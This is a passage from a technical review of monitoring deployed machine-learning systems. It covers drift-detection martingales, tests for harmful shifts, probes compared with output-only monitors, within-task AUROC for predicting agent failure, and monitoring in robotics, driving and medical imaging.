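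An imaginary bettor then bets against this, starting with a wealth of 1. Before each input, the bettor chooses a function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1. The input then multiplies the wealth by f(p). Without drift, no choice of f can make the wealth grow on average. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if f never increases with p and the inputs are exchangeable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

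Take f(p) = 2(1 − p), which pays when p-values are small, and suppose that the inputs change after the third:

| Input | p-value | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 4.50 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 7.21 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 13.69 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 24.65 |

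The alarm comes at input 9, the sixth after the change. No single one of these p-values would stand out in a day's traffic, but a run of six small ones is unusual.

The 5% limit holds for as long as the monitor runs, but only if normal traffic is exchangeable. It often isn't, because night-time images differ from daytime ones and requests from one user resemble each other. A betting strategy that adapts to recent p-values can profit from an ordinary daily cycle and raise a false alarm. Comparing each input with reference records from the same time of day and sampling only a few requests per user would reduce this problem.

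### Keeping drifted inputs out of the reference pool

The standard martingale adds every new score to the pool, so drifted inputs gradually make later drifted inputs look normal. Suppose the pool holds 100 normal scores, and every score after a change is higher than all of them. The first changed input has a p-value below 0.01. After 100 changed inputs, they make up half of the pool, and new p-values are spread between 0 and about 0.5. After 900, new p-values range from 0 to 0.9 and average 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected without drift. Changes soon after deployment are the easiest to miss, because the pool is still small.

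A fixed reference set avoids this contamination but creates another problem. If its scores happen to be slightly low, all later inputs will seem slightly high, and a bettor can learn this and win without any drift. With 100 reference scores, the average p-value is typically off by about 0.03. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a remedy that Shaer and colleagues published earlier the same year, which taxes every bet. The wealth is multiplied by

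1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε),

where η, between −1 and 1, is the direction and size of the bet, ε is a margin for the error in the reference set, and κ is a scaling factor. In this version, p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the margin, the simplest choice of ε is 0.043. The average p-value therefore has to fall below 0.457 or rise above 0.543 before a bet pays.

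The taxed bets still react slowly if the change comes late, because bets placed before the change lose money. During normal operation, the table's fixed bet typically shrinks the wealth by 26% per input. After 100 normal inputs, a bettor using it would need about 56 inputs like the last six in the table to reach a wealth of 20, whereas a bettor starting afresh would need five.

Liu and colleagues solve this by starting a new betting strategy at every input. Each strategy gets a small slice of the initial wealth and doesn't bet it until its turn, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The slices add up to 1, which preserves the limit on false alarms. The slices shrink slowly, so the strategy that starts at input 4,001 still gets about 1/400,000 of the wealth. At the growth rate in the table, its wealth would reach 20 after about 27 inputs.

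In simulations with a change of one standard deviation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' method grew from 24 inputs, when the change came at once, to 216, when it came after 4,000 normal inputs. For the latest changes that Liu and colleagues simulated, their own method was two to four times faster. They also tested both methods on images, using the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. When the images became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, and with 1,000 reference images, Liu and colleagues' method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. The older method was faster when the corruption began after 125 images, because it places no bets during a warm-up period. Liu and colleagues prove that for any monitor with a lifelong limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

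The bound on false alarms also includes the chance that the error margin is too small. If α is 5% and that chance is also 5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed without taxing the bets. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Without drift, the probability that new input number t falls into gap j is

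(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t),

where Nⱼ is the number of earlier new inputs in that gap. With three reference scores, the first new score has a 1/4 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, the second has a 2/5 chance, because the first result suggests that the gap is wide. Bets against these probabilities are exactly fair, so the false-alarm limit is α with no extra term, averaged over possible reference sets.

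The method does especially well with small reference sets. In tests on images that were corrupted from the start, it took 20 images to detect 80% of the corruptions when it had 50 reference images. The standard martingale took 40, and Shaer and colleagues' method took 94. With 20 reference images, Kuang and Xia's method took 28 images and the standard martingale took 176, while Shaer and colleagues' method did not reach 80% within 5,000. Kuang and Xia do not compare their method with the restarting bets, which should have an advantage when the change comes late.

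A small reference set also limits what any method can detect. Suppose scores follow a bell curve that shifts by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores and a false-alarm limit of α = 5%, Kuang and Xia's bound implies that no monitor that keeps to this limit for every possible distribution can detect more than 72% of such changes, however long it runs. Detection also depends on the type of bet. When the scores became more spread out but kept the same centre, bets on higher or lower scores almost never detected the change within 1,000 inputs, while bets on extreme scores nearly always did. A team can split the initial wealth equally between the two types, which guarantees at least half the wealth that the better one would have produced alone.

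### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

A martingale on inputs responds to harmless changes, such as the difference between Monday's traffic and Tuesday's, and can miss harmful ones. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated changes in class frequencies. Only a small fraction of their martingales detected a change that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

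Measuring harm directly requires at least some labels. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate beyond a stated tolerance, and three recent methods test for this or something close to it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) tests whether a change in the inputs can explain the model's current errors. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) tests whether the expected loss exceeds a limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2026) runs a similar test with few labels.

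| Method | Condition it tests for | Labels needed | Limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Errors no longer fit the reference data, after correcting for changed inputs | One for every input | 1% in the speed tests | 116 to 190 labelled inputs |
| Timans and colleagues | Expected loss exceeds a fixed limit at some step | One after every decision | Chosen by the user | A proven bound under some conditions |
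| Zhang and colleagues | Average loss since deployment exceeds the reference loss by more than a tolerance | 1 per step, plus 15 unlabelled inputs | 25% by default | About 160 steps for images, 220 for a language model |

The delays are not directly comparable, because the datasets, the sizes of the changes and the false-alarm limits all differ.

#### Correcting for changed inputs

WATCH scores each input by the model's error, such as the difference between the predicted and the true value. It then computes a p-value, weighting the reference errors to match the new traffic. If patients over 70 are twice as common in a hospital's new traffic as in its reference data, the reference errors on those patients get twice the weight. A network estimates the weights by learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone. If only this second martingale rises,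 the weights have corrected for the change. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the martingale on errors raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on data about medical spending. After the 500th of 3,000 inputs, they changed the mix of people in a way that did no harm. The model's prediction intervals were designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they still did so at least that often. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. In a test with brightened images, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and medium changes, only for the most severe one.

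When the relation between inputs and labels changed, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled inputs to detect it on three datasets. A betting method from Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often the prediction intervals miss, needed 537, 603 and 803. The standard martingale, which does not use WATCH's weights, was just as fast as WATCH, so the weights do not explain the speed. WATCH's lead also shrank when the methods were compared under a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20,000 inputs between false alarms. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 inputs, and the betting method needed 111, 154 and 193.

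WATCH tests for unusually small errors as well as unusually large ones, so an alarm does not necessarily indicate harm and could mean that the model has become more accurate. Its guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are right, and a poor estimate can set off an alarm by itself.

#### Betting on the losses

Timans and colleagues avoid these difficulties by betting on the losses themselves. Their wealth is

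M_t = Π (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)),

where zᵢ is the loss at step i, between 0 and 1, ε is the highest acceptable expected loss, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. This requires no reference data and no assumption about the kind of drift. Suppose ε is 5%, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is always 1. Each correct output then multiplies the wealth by 0.95, and each error multiplies it by 1.95. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is 1. If the error rate rises to 20%, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 20 in about 32 labelled outputs. If it rises to only 10%, this takes about 145, and no other fixed bet would be noticeably faster.

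The method can monitor many settings of a system at once, such as different cut-offs for rejecting an input. The false-alarm limit applies to each setting separately, so it isn't guaranteed if an operator keeps switching to whichever setting looks best.

#### Stretching a few labels

Immediate labels for every output are rare outside of experiments. Zhang and colleagues have a second model supply labels for the unlabelled inputs, and use the true labels to correct that model's mistakes:

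estimated loss = loss on unlabelled inputs, by the second model's labels + (true loss − loss by the second model's labels, both on labelled inputs).

If the second model's labels imply an error rate of 4% on the unlabelled inputs and 5% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 7%, the estimate is 4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%. A bad second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of current traffic, so they can't be drawn from user complaints.

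In the image test, noise gradually raised the loss until it crossed the permitted level at step 600. The method raised its alarm at about step 760, and a version that used only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 800. A method without any labels never raised an alarm. In a test with a small language model that answered questions, the loss crossed the permitted level at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, and the version with only true labels at about step 530. The second model shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the other, but required labelling 15 inputs per step. Better labelling models shortened the delay further. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the alarm in the question-answering test came at step 450 on average.

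The chance of a false alarm, up to 25% in these experiments, is high for an alarm that might take a system out of service, and reducing it would lengthen the delays. The method also averages the loss over all steps since deployment, so a late failure raises the average slowly. Suppose a system's error rate is 2% for 10,000 steps, then jumps to 10%, and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The average exceeds 4% only after another 3,333 steps, so even a monitor that measured the error rate exactly would have to wait that long. Zhang and colleagues chose this target to detect persistent degradation. A team that needs to catch sudden failures would do better with a test like that of Timans and colleagues, which counts a single step above the limit as a violation.

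#### Choosing which inputs to label

When labels are too scarce for any continuous test, region shares can help a team decide which inputs to label. On Monday in the first example, a random sample of 150 inputs would contain only seven or eight from region C, where most of the extra failures are expected. Labeling 50 inputs from each region instead would reduce the standard error of region C's estimated failure rate from 18 percentage points to 7. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team then has to weight each region's result by its share of the traffic, as in the original calculation. The team can also use these labels to check whether the old failure rates still hold.

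## Testing what the monitor has learned

A monitor can rank failures well for reasons its builders did not intend. A probe on a model's internal features may only duplicate what the model's outputs already show. A monitor of agent runs may have learned which tasks are hard but nothing about how the current run is going. Either monitor can have a high AUROC on an ordinary test set, so builders need extra comparisons to detect these problems.

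### Do internal features add anything?

Reading internal features takes storage and access to the model, so a monitor that uses them should outperform one that uses only external signals. Advani and colleagues made this comparison on the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet. Their output-only monitor used 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness. Each monitor in the table predicts whether the mean lane error in a frame exceeds 0.5 metres.

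| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty score on overhead-view features | 0.729 |
| Probe on camera and overhead-view features | 0.780 |
| Output-only monitor | 0.825 |
| Outputs and internal features together | 0.811 |

The output-only monitor did best, although the network computes its outputs from the internal features. The probe probably did worse because it used a short summary of those features, which omits much of the detail that the network's later layers turn into lane shapes.

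Even if the probe scores lower, the internal features could still contain information that the outputs lack. To check this, Advani and colleagues ran an augmentation test, in which they trained one monitor on the outputs and another on the outputs plus the internal features, then compared the two on the same frames. Adding the internal features changed AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the change was +0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273).

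They also tried combining the two monitors' finished scores, which raised AUROC by 0.0069 (−0.0021 to 0.0151). If an operator rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, this combination would lower the failure rate among the remaining frames from 32.86% to 32.78%. The intervals allow for a small benefit but make a gain of more than about 0.03 unlikely.

For the path planner VAD, the external signals were 24 numbers: the driving command, nine values describing the car's own state, and six points on the planned path. The probe used 512 numbers from the network's planning stage.

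| A frame counts as a failure if the planned path | Probe | External signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more than 2 m from the driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| is more than 2 m away on average, or adds a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| is more than 1 m to the side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
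| touches the road boundary when the driver's does not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The tests in the first three rows are partly circular, because their labels depend on the planned path, which the external monitor receives. The last two rows are a fairer test, since the external monitor did not receive the positions of other road users and road edges that determine their labels. Internal features still gave no statistically clear advantage in those two rows.

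The result depends on using a strong external monitor. Under the failure definition that includes collisions, a monitor using only the car's state and the driving command scored 0.753, and one using the planned path and the command scored 0.815, both below the probe's 0.844. A paper that compared its probe only with either of these monitors would have reported a benefit from internal access.

Novelty, which was fairly informative in LaneSegNet, was almost useless here. Scores on VAD's camera and overhead-view features had AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526.

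The audit covered only two models and used recorded drives, not live ones. Its probes were small networks that took summaries of the features as input, and a larger probe might extract more. Advani and colleagues did not test whether internal features become more useful when conditions change.

Experiments on language models provide some evidence that monitors benefit slightly from using the model's original activations. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. One monitor used activations from the original conversation. Others used activations from an altered copy of the conversation, which the researchers had paraphrased, packed into a single message or given an added system prompt. The original activations gave the highest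 average AUROC in every setting, but the lead over the best altered copy was at most 0.014.

A single number, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, scored 0.92 to 0.96 on this task, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the original activations. The gap was often wider on questions where rewording changed the model's answer without the hint. Averaging over all cases can therefore understate how much access to the model's internals matters for some groups of questions.

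*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from using linear probes on the internal states of small language-model agents. The probes were used to stop runs that were likely to fail, while aiming to let 95% of successful runs finish. On shopping tasks with the model Qwen3-1.7B, they saved 41.6% of the generated tokens, compared with 9.9% for a monitor of the agent's behaviour. Adding the behavioural features to the probes brought no further gain.

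However, the behavioural monitor had only a few easily computed features, such as the number of tokens generated and the number of earlier error messages, which contain little information about the task. An agent's internal state contains such information from the first step, so the probes may have done better partly because they could recognise hard tasks. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of each split. This stops a probe from scoring well by memorising tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

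### A failing run or a hard task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two software-repair tasks. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Now take a predictor that receives no data from the runs and gives every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 20 runs form 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run:

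| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Successful run |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But all ten attempts at a task have the same score, so the predictor's AUROC within each task is 0.50, and it can't help anyone decide which of those attempts to stop.

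Pooled AUROC, which uses all the runs together, is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same agent. Here w is 18%, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, it was about 0.07% for one of the agents in the study. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would then add only 0.0003 to the pooled figure, if the cross-task comparisons stayed the same.

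Within-task AUROC removes the effect of task difficulty by comparing each failed run only with successful runs of the same task by the same agent. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails therefore drop out, and each remaining task counts in proportion to its number of such pairs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on large collections of repeated runs. The table compares monitors that use the current run so far with a predictor that uses only the failure rate of the other attempts at the same task.

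| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Other attempts only, pooled | Current run, pooled | Current run, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, after 5 turns | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-rebench, after 2 to 20 turns | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.985 (median) | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The first two collections contain software tasks, and LiveClawBench covers ten domains. A fourth collection has 5,000 runs from each of two models whose internal states the researchers could compute. Probes on those states had an average within-task AUROC of 0.51 for both models.

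Monitors built by other teams did no better at the start of a run. A reconstruction of the automata monitor described earlier matched the published AUROC of about 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs, but after one turn its AUROC was only 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task. EarlyEval, a published system for stopping runs early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52.

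Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the typical AUROC of early monitors at 0.50 to 0.55. Their tests could miss a weak signal. For one of the two models, the probe test ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not one of 0.53.

Failure becomes easier to detect as a run goes on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Detection also depends on the agent. On LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, so a monitor that works on a weak agent may stop working when a team upgrades the model. Ruan and colleagues' agents used small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so their probes may have detected real signs of trouble in the runs. They could check this by computing within-task AUROCs, because they recorded four or eight attempts at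 each task.

The augmentation test also works for run data. On LiveClawBench, predicting failure from the failure rate of the other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Using the complete current run gave 0.726, and combining the two gave 0.923, so the run added only 0.029 to the AUROC of the failure rate alone.

Some evaluations also give a monitor information it would not have in service. If a test cuts every run at 25% of its length, the monitor receives 5 steps of a 20-step run and 25 steps of a 100-step run. The number of steps received therefore reveals the run's final length, which is related to failure. The rebuilt automata monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested this way and 0.57 at a fixed number of turns with about the same amount of data. Predicting failure from final length alone gave 0.61. The comparison suggested earlier for customer-service agents should therefore be made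 after a fixed number of steps rather than after 20% of each run.

The same confound has been found in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 192,315 answers by the model DeepSeek-R1. The success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes of internal states. Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, which uses the internal state after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when answers to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when answers were compared only with others to the same problem.

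Many datasets contain only one attempt per problem, so attempts at the same problem can't be compared. Even a high pooled AUROC then can't show whether a probe detects anything about the attempt. In that case, Bulut recommends checking whether the probe improves on a baseline that uses only the question.

Two other papers on reasoning found a similar drop. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that predictions of correctness became much less accurate when the comparison included only answers to the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one measure of a model's certainty ranked correct answers above incorrect ones in 80% of pairs from different questions but only 58% of pairs from the same question.

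The signal within a problem is sometimes stronger. *ReasonOps* (2026), which sorts a model's reasoning into types of steps, reports a classifier with a within-problem AUROC of 0.70 to 0.72. The classifier used complete reasoning traces, so the result is evidence that bad reasoning looks different by the end, but it doesn't show that a monitor can detect it early.

### Turns and straight roads

In the driving audit, the hard and easy tasks were different manoeuvres. One failure definition for VAD counted a frame as failed if the planned path ended more than 10 degrees off the driver's direction. A monitor that received only the driving command had an AUROC of 0.795. These errors are rare when the car drives straight and common when it turns, so the command is enough to separate most failures from most successes.

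The probe reached 0.910 on this definition and the external signals 0.922. But on strongly curved paths, where heading errors are most common, Advani and colleagues found that every monitor performed close to chance. For sideways errors, the best AUROC fell from 0.909 overall to about 0.70 on these paths. A car could use the heading monitor to drive more carefully in turns, but it could do that from the driving command alone.

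Some robot results may have the same weakness. In the calibration tests by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, every task on the real Franka arm had the same failure rate, so recognising the task could not help the monitor predict failure. This may partly explain why its AUROC was much lower there than in simulation, although real and simulated runs also differ in other ways.

### Uses for predicting hard tasks

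An operator who can predict which tasks are hard can give them to a stronger model or a person, or use a limited token budget on tasks the agent is likely to solve. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the budget option by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy chose a task, drew one of its recorded runs at random and deducted that run's tokens from the budget. With 2 million tokens and 500 tasks, trying the tasks in rotation solved 53. A policy that ranked tasks by another model's success rate divided by average token use solved about 167, and a policy that used the agent's own success rates solved 173.

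Stopping unpromising runs was far less effective. On 250 tasks with the other model, a policy that tried tasks in rotation and stopped runs the monitor flagged after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by expected success. It also did no better than rotation without a monitor. With the monitor added, the policy that chose tasks by expected success solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, but chance could explain these differences.

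In tests with simulated monitors of different quality, early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens, probably because a tight budget already goes to tasks on which most runs succeed, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

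These thresholds apply to an operator who wants to solve as many tasks as possible and doesn't mind which ones. A customer who needs one particular bug fixed gains nothing if the agent solves an easier one. The ranking also requires earlier attempts at the same tasks, and the replay supplied each task's average cost in advance. An operator would have to estimate a new task's difficulty from its description.

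### When acting on an alarm does harm

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 60%, their system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that it was likely to fail.

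On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions cut the success rate of an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 35–39%. An agent using GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 percentage points.

Let p be the share of runs that fail without interventions, r the share of those that interventions rescue, and d the share of the other runs that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

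p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so interventions help only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was 89%, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the success rate by 2.8 points. The pilot's estimate of d is rough, because only about one run in nine succeeded without interventions.

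The rates r and d mix the accuracy of the monitor with the effect of the intervention. To separate them, let s be the chance that an intervention saves a flagged run that was going to fail, and q the chance that it spoils a flagged run that was going to succeed. If a rescued run is worth as much as a spoiled one, acting on an alarm pays when

PPV > q / (s + q).

Take the monitor from the section on thresholds, which catches 70% of failures and flags 10% of successes. Suppose that s is 30% and q is 10%, so the positive predictive value has to exceed 25%. In 1,000 runs:

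| Share of runs that fail | PPV | Runs saved | Runs spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44% | 21 of 70 | 9 of 90 | 12 more successes |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6% | 2 of 7 | 10 of 99 | 8 fewer successes |

The same monitor and the same intervention help an unreliable system and harm a reliable one.

In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, the timing of the monitor's interventions was also little better than random. An agent using Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly without interventions, 51% with interventions triggered by the monitor, and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. The monitor's AUROC was pooled over only 21 test tasks, so part of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

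All the observed losses on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening that early. They also calculated that, with perfect predictions, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise the success rate by 4 to 8 points, while running every question twice and always choosing the better answer would raise it by 7 to 11 points.

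Acting on alarms worked better in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which stops flagged runs of coding agents and restarts them using information from the stopped attempt. At false-positive rates of 10% and 25%, this raised the share of solved tasks by 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points. Restarting without that information used fewer tokens but gained only 0.2 to 2.6 points. The method ignores alarms during the first 20 steps and is trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, both of which may have helped.

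### A checklist

Baselines to compare the monitor with:

- A predictor that uses only what is known before the run, such as the task description, the model, the driving command, or the failure rate of earlier attempts.
- A monitor that uses all the external signals together, tuned as carefully as the one with internal access.
- The same external monitor with internal features added, tested on the same cases, with an interval for the difference.
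- For interventions, the same system with no interventions, with random interventions at the same rate, and with the same budget spent on second attempts or on choosing tasks.

Splits and test data:

- Keep all runs of a task, and all frames of a scene, on the same side of every split.
- Record several attempts at each task by the same agent. With 50 tasks that each have five failures and five successes, a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 can be distinguished from chance. Only 22% to 41% of the combinations of task and model in the agent study had mixed outcomes, so finding 50 such tasks may mean trying 120 to 230.
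- Compare runs after a fixed number of steps, not after a fixed share of their length.

Metrics to report:

- Pooled and within-task AUROC, together with the share of pairs that come from the same task. For a car, compute AUROC separately for straight driving and for turns.
- Results for several definitions of failure, including one that depends on information the external monitor does not receive.
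- The early true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the positive predictive value at the failure rate expected in service.
- The numbers of runs that interventions rescue and spoil, from a pilot that runs the same tasks with and without them.

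## How monitoring compares across fields of use

A team that monitors a robot arm can check within minutes whether an alarm was right, because the run soon succeeds or fails. A hospital whose model predicts whether patients will die within two weeks has to wait two weeks to check an alarm. The table compares this delay and other conditions across six fields.

| Field | Signals available | How often the system fails | Delay of labels | Useful lead time | Cost of a false alarm | Usual methods |
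|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Camera images, joint readings, internal features, planned movements | 58–64% of runs in deliberately hard tests | Minutes, until the run ends | Seconds, to stop the arm | A lost run and an operator's time | Novelty scores, probes |
| Driving | Camera images, lane maps, planned paths | 14–80% of frames, depending on the definition | Seconds for the driver's own path, much longer for a true lane map | Seconds, to brake or hand over control | Needless braking | Checks on outputs, novelty scores, probes |
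| Language-model agents | Messages, tool calls, errors, sometimes internal states | 84% of runs for SWE-agent | Minutes if a test can check the result, otherwise days | A few steps, before an action that can't be undone | A good run spoiled | Language-model judges, rules, probes |
| Medical AI | Scans, patient records, missing or late inputs | Seldom known | Days to months | Days to weeks, to re-test the model | Staff time for the re-test | Checks against doctors' labels, drift tests |
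| Industrial equipment | Vibration, temperature, pressure, flow | Rarely on any one day, but parts wear out | Until the part fails, or never if someone replaces it first | Days to weeks, to plan a repair | An unnecessary inspection or shutdown | Control charts, forecasts of remaining life |
| Data centres | Metrics, logs, records of requests | Rarely in any one minute | Minutes for an outage, longer for its cause | Minutes, to move traffic elsewhere | An engineer's interrupted work | Thresholds on metrics, log analysis |

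The percentages come from the experiments described earlier, so failure rates in service may be far lower. The lead times and costs are estimates based on what an operator would have to do after an alarm.

### Shared methods, different conditions

Much of the mathematics is the same in every field. Factories used a version of the Mahalanobis score long before anyone applied it to a robot's latent representation. Hospitals test for drift with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the comparison of two groups of embeddings described earlier. Temporal-difference training can calibrate a robot monitor or predict when a machine will wear out.

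Some methods depend on the field. Agents leave written records, and a second language model can read and grade these records. In the sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed, this was the only technique for checking a model's written reasoning. In industry, engineers forecast how long a part will last, which makes sense because nearly every part fails if used long enough. A robot's run may not fail, so its monitor has to estimate whether it will fail as well as when.

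Most of the other differences between fields come from operating conditions. For example, a conformal threshold with a 5% false-positive rate requires at least 19 successful cases. If a robot's runs last two minutes, a team can record 19 of them in 38 minutes. A hospital that judges its traffic in separate 14-day windows needs 266 days to collect 19 windows, and its patients and procedures will probably change in that time. The calculation is the same for both, but the assumption of exchangeability is much harder to defend in the hospital.

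The right threshold also depends on how the system can respond to a warning. A robot arm can often pause for a minute without harm, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause an accident. The two could therefore need very different thresholds even if they use the same score.

### Drift alarms in medicine

Hospitals check radiology AI tools against labels that radiologists write by hand afterwards, which takes a lot of skilled work, according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. A drift test needs no labels, but it can replace these checks only if its alarms coincide with lost accuracy. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice, and that the literature contains few accounts of monitoring such tools in use.

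Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their monitor used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare recent X-rays with older ones, representing each X-ray by a compressed version of the image and a classifier's outputs for 14 conditions. It detected the pandemic's first wave after some delay, while the classifier's AUROC stayed stable.

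Kore and colleagues treat this as an argument for drift detection, because a hospital should re-test its model when a new disease arrives, even if the usual score looks fine. For an operator who wants an alarm only when accuracy falls, it was a false alarm. However, the stable AUROC was an average over conditions, so performance on one condition could have fallen without a noticeable change in the average. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, and the scores for single conditions were the most sensitive.

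The same experiments showed that such a test can need a lot of data. With 500 X-rays in each group, the test missed every simulated increase in the share of men, and with 4,000 it detected an increase of 40%. A small provider may take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons that Kore and colleagues could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in patients over 65.

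*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found a closer link between drift and harm in a model that predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The study used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. To detect drift without waiting to learn which patients died, it applied MMD to the outputs of a network trained on the reference patients.

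At one hospital, the monitor detected changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure and blood clots. It did not detect the change when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which checks for heart damage. It also detected the difference when researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones. The shifts it detected lowered the model's AUROC, average precision or both. For example, AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing.

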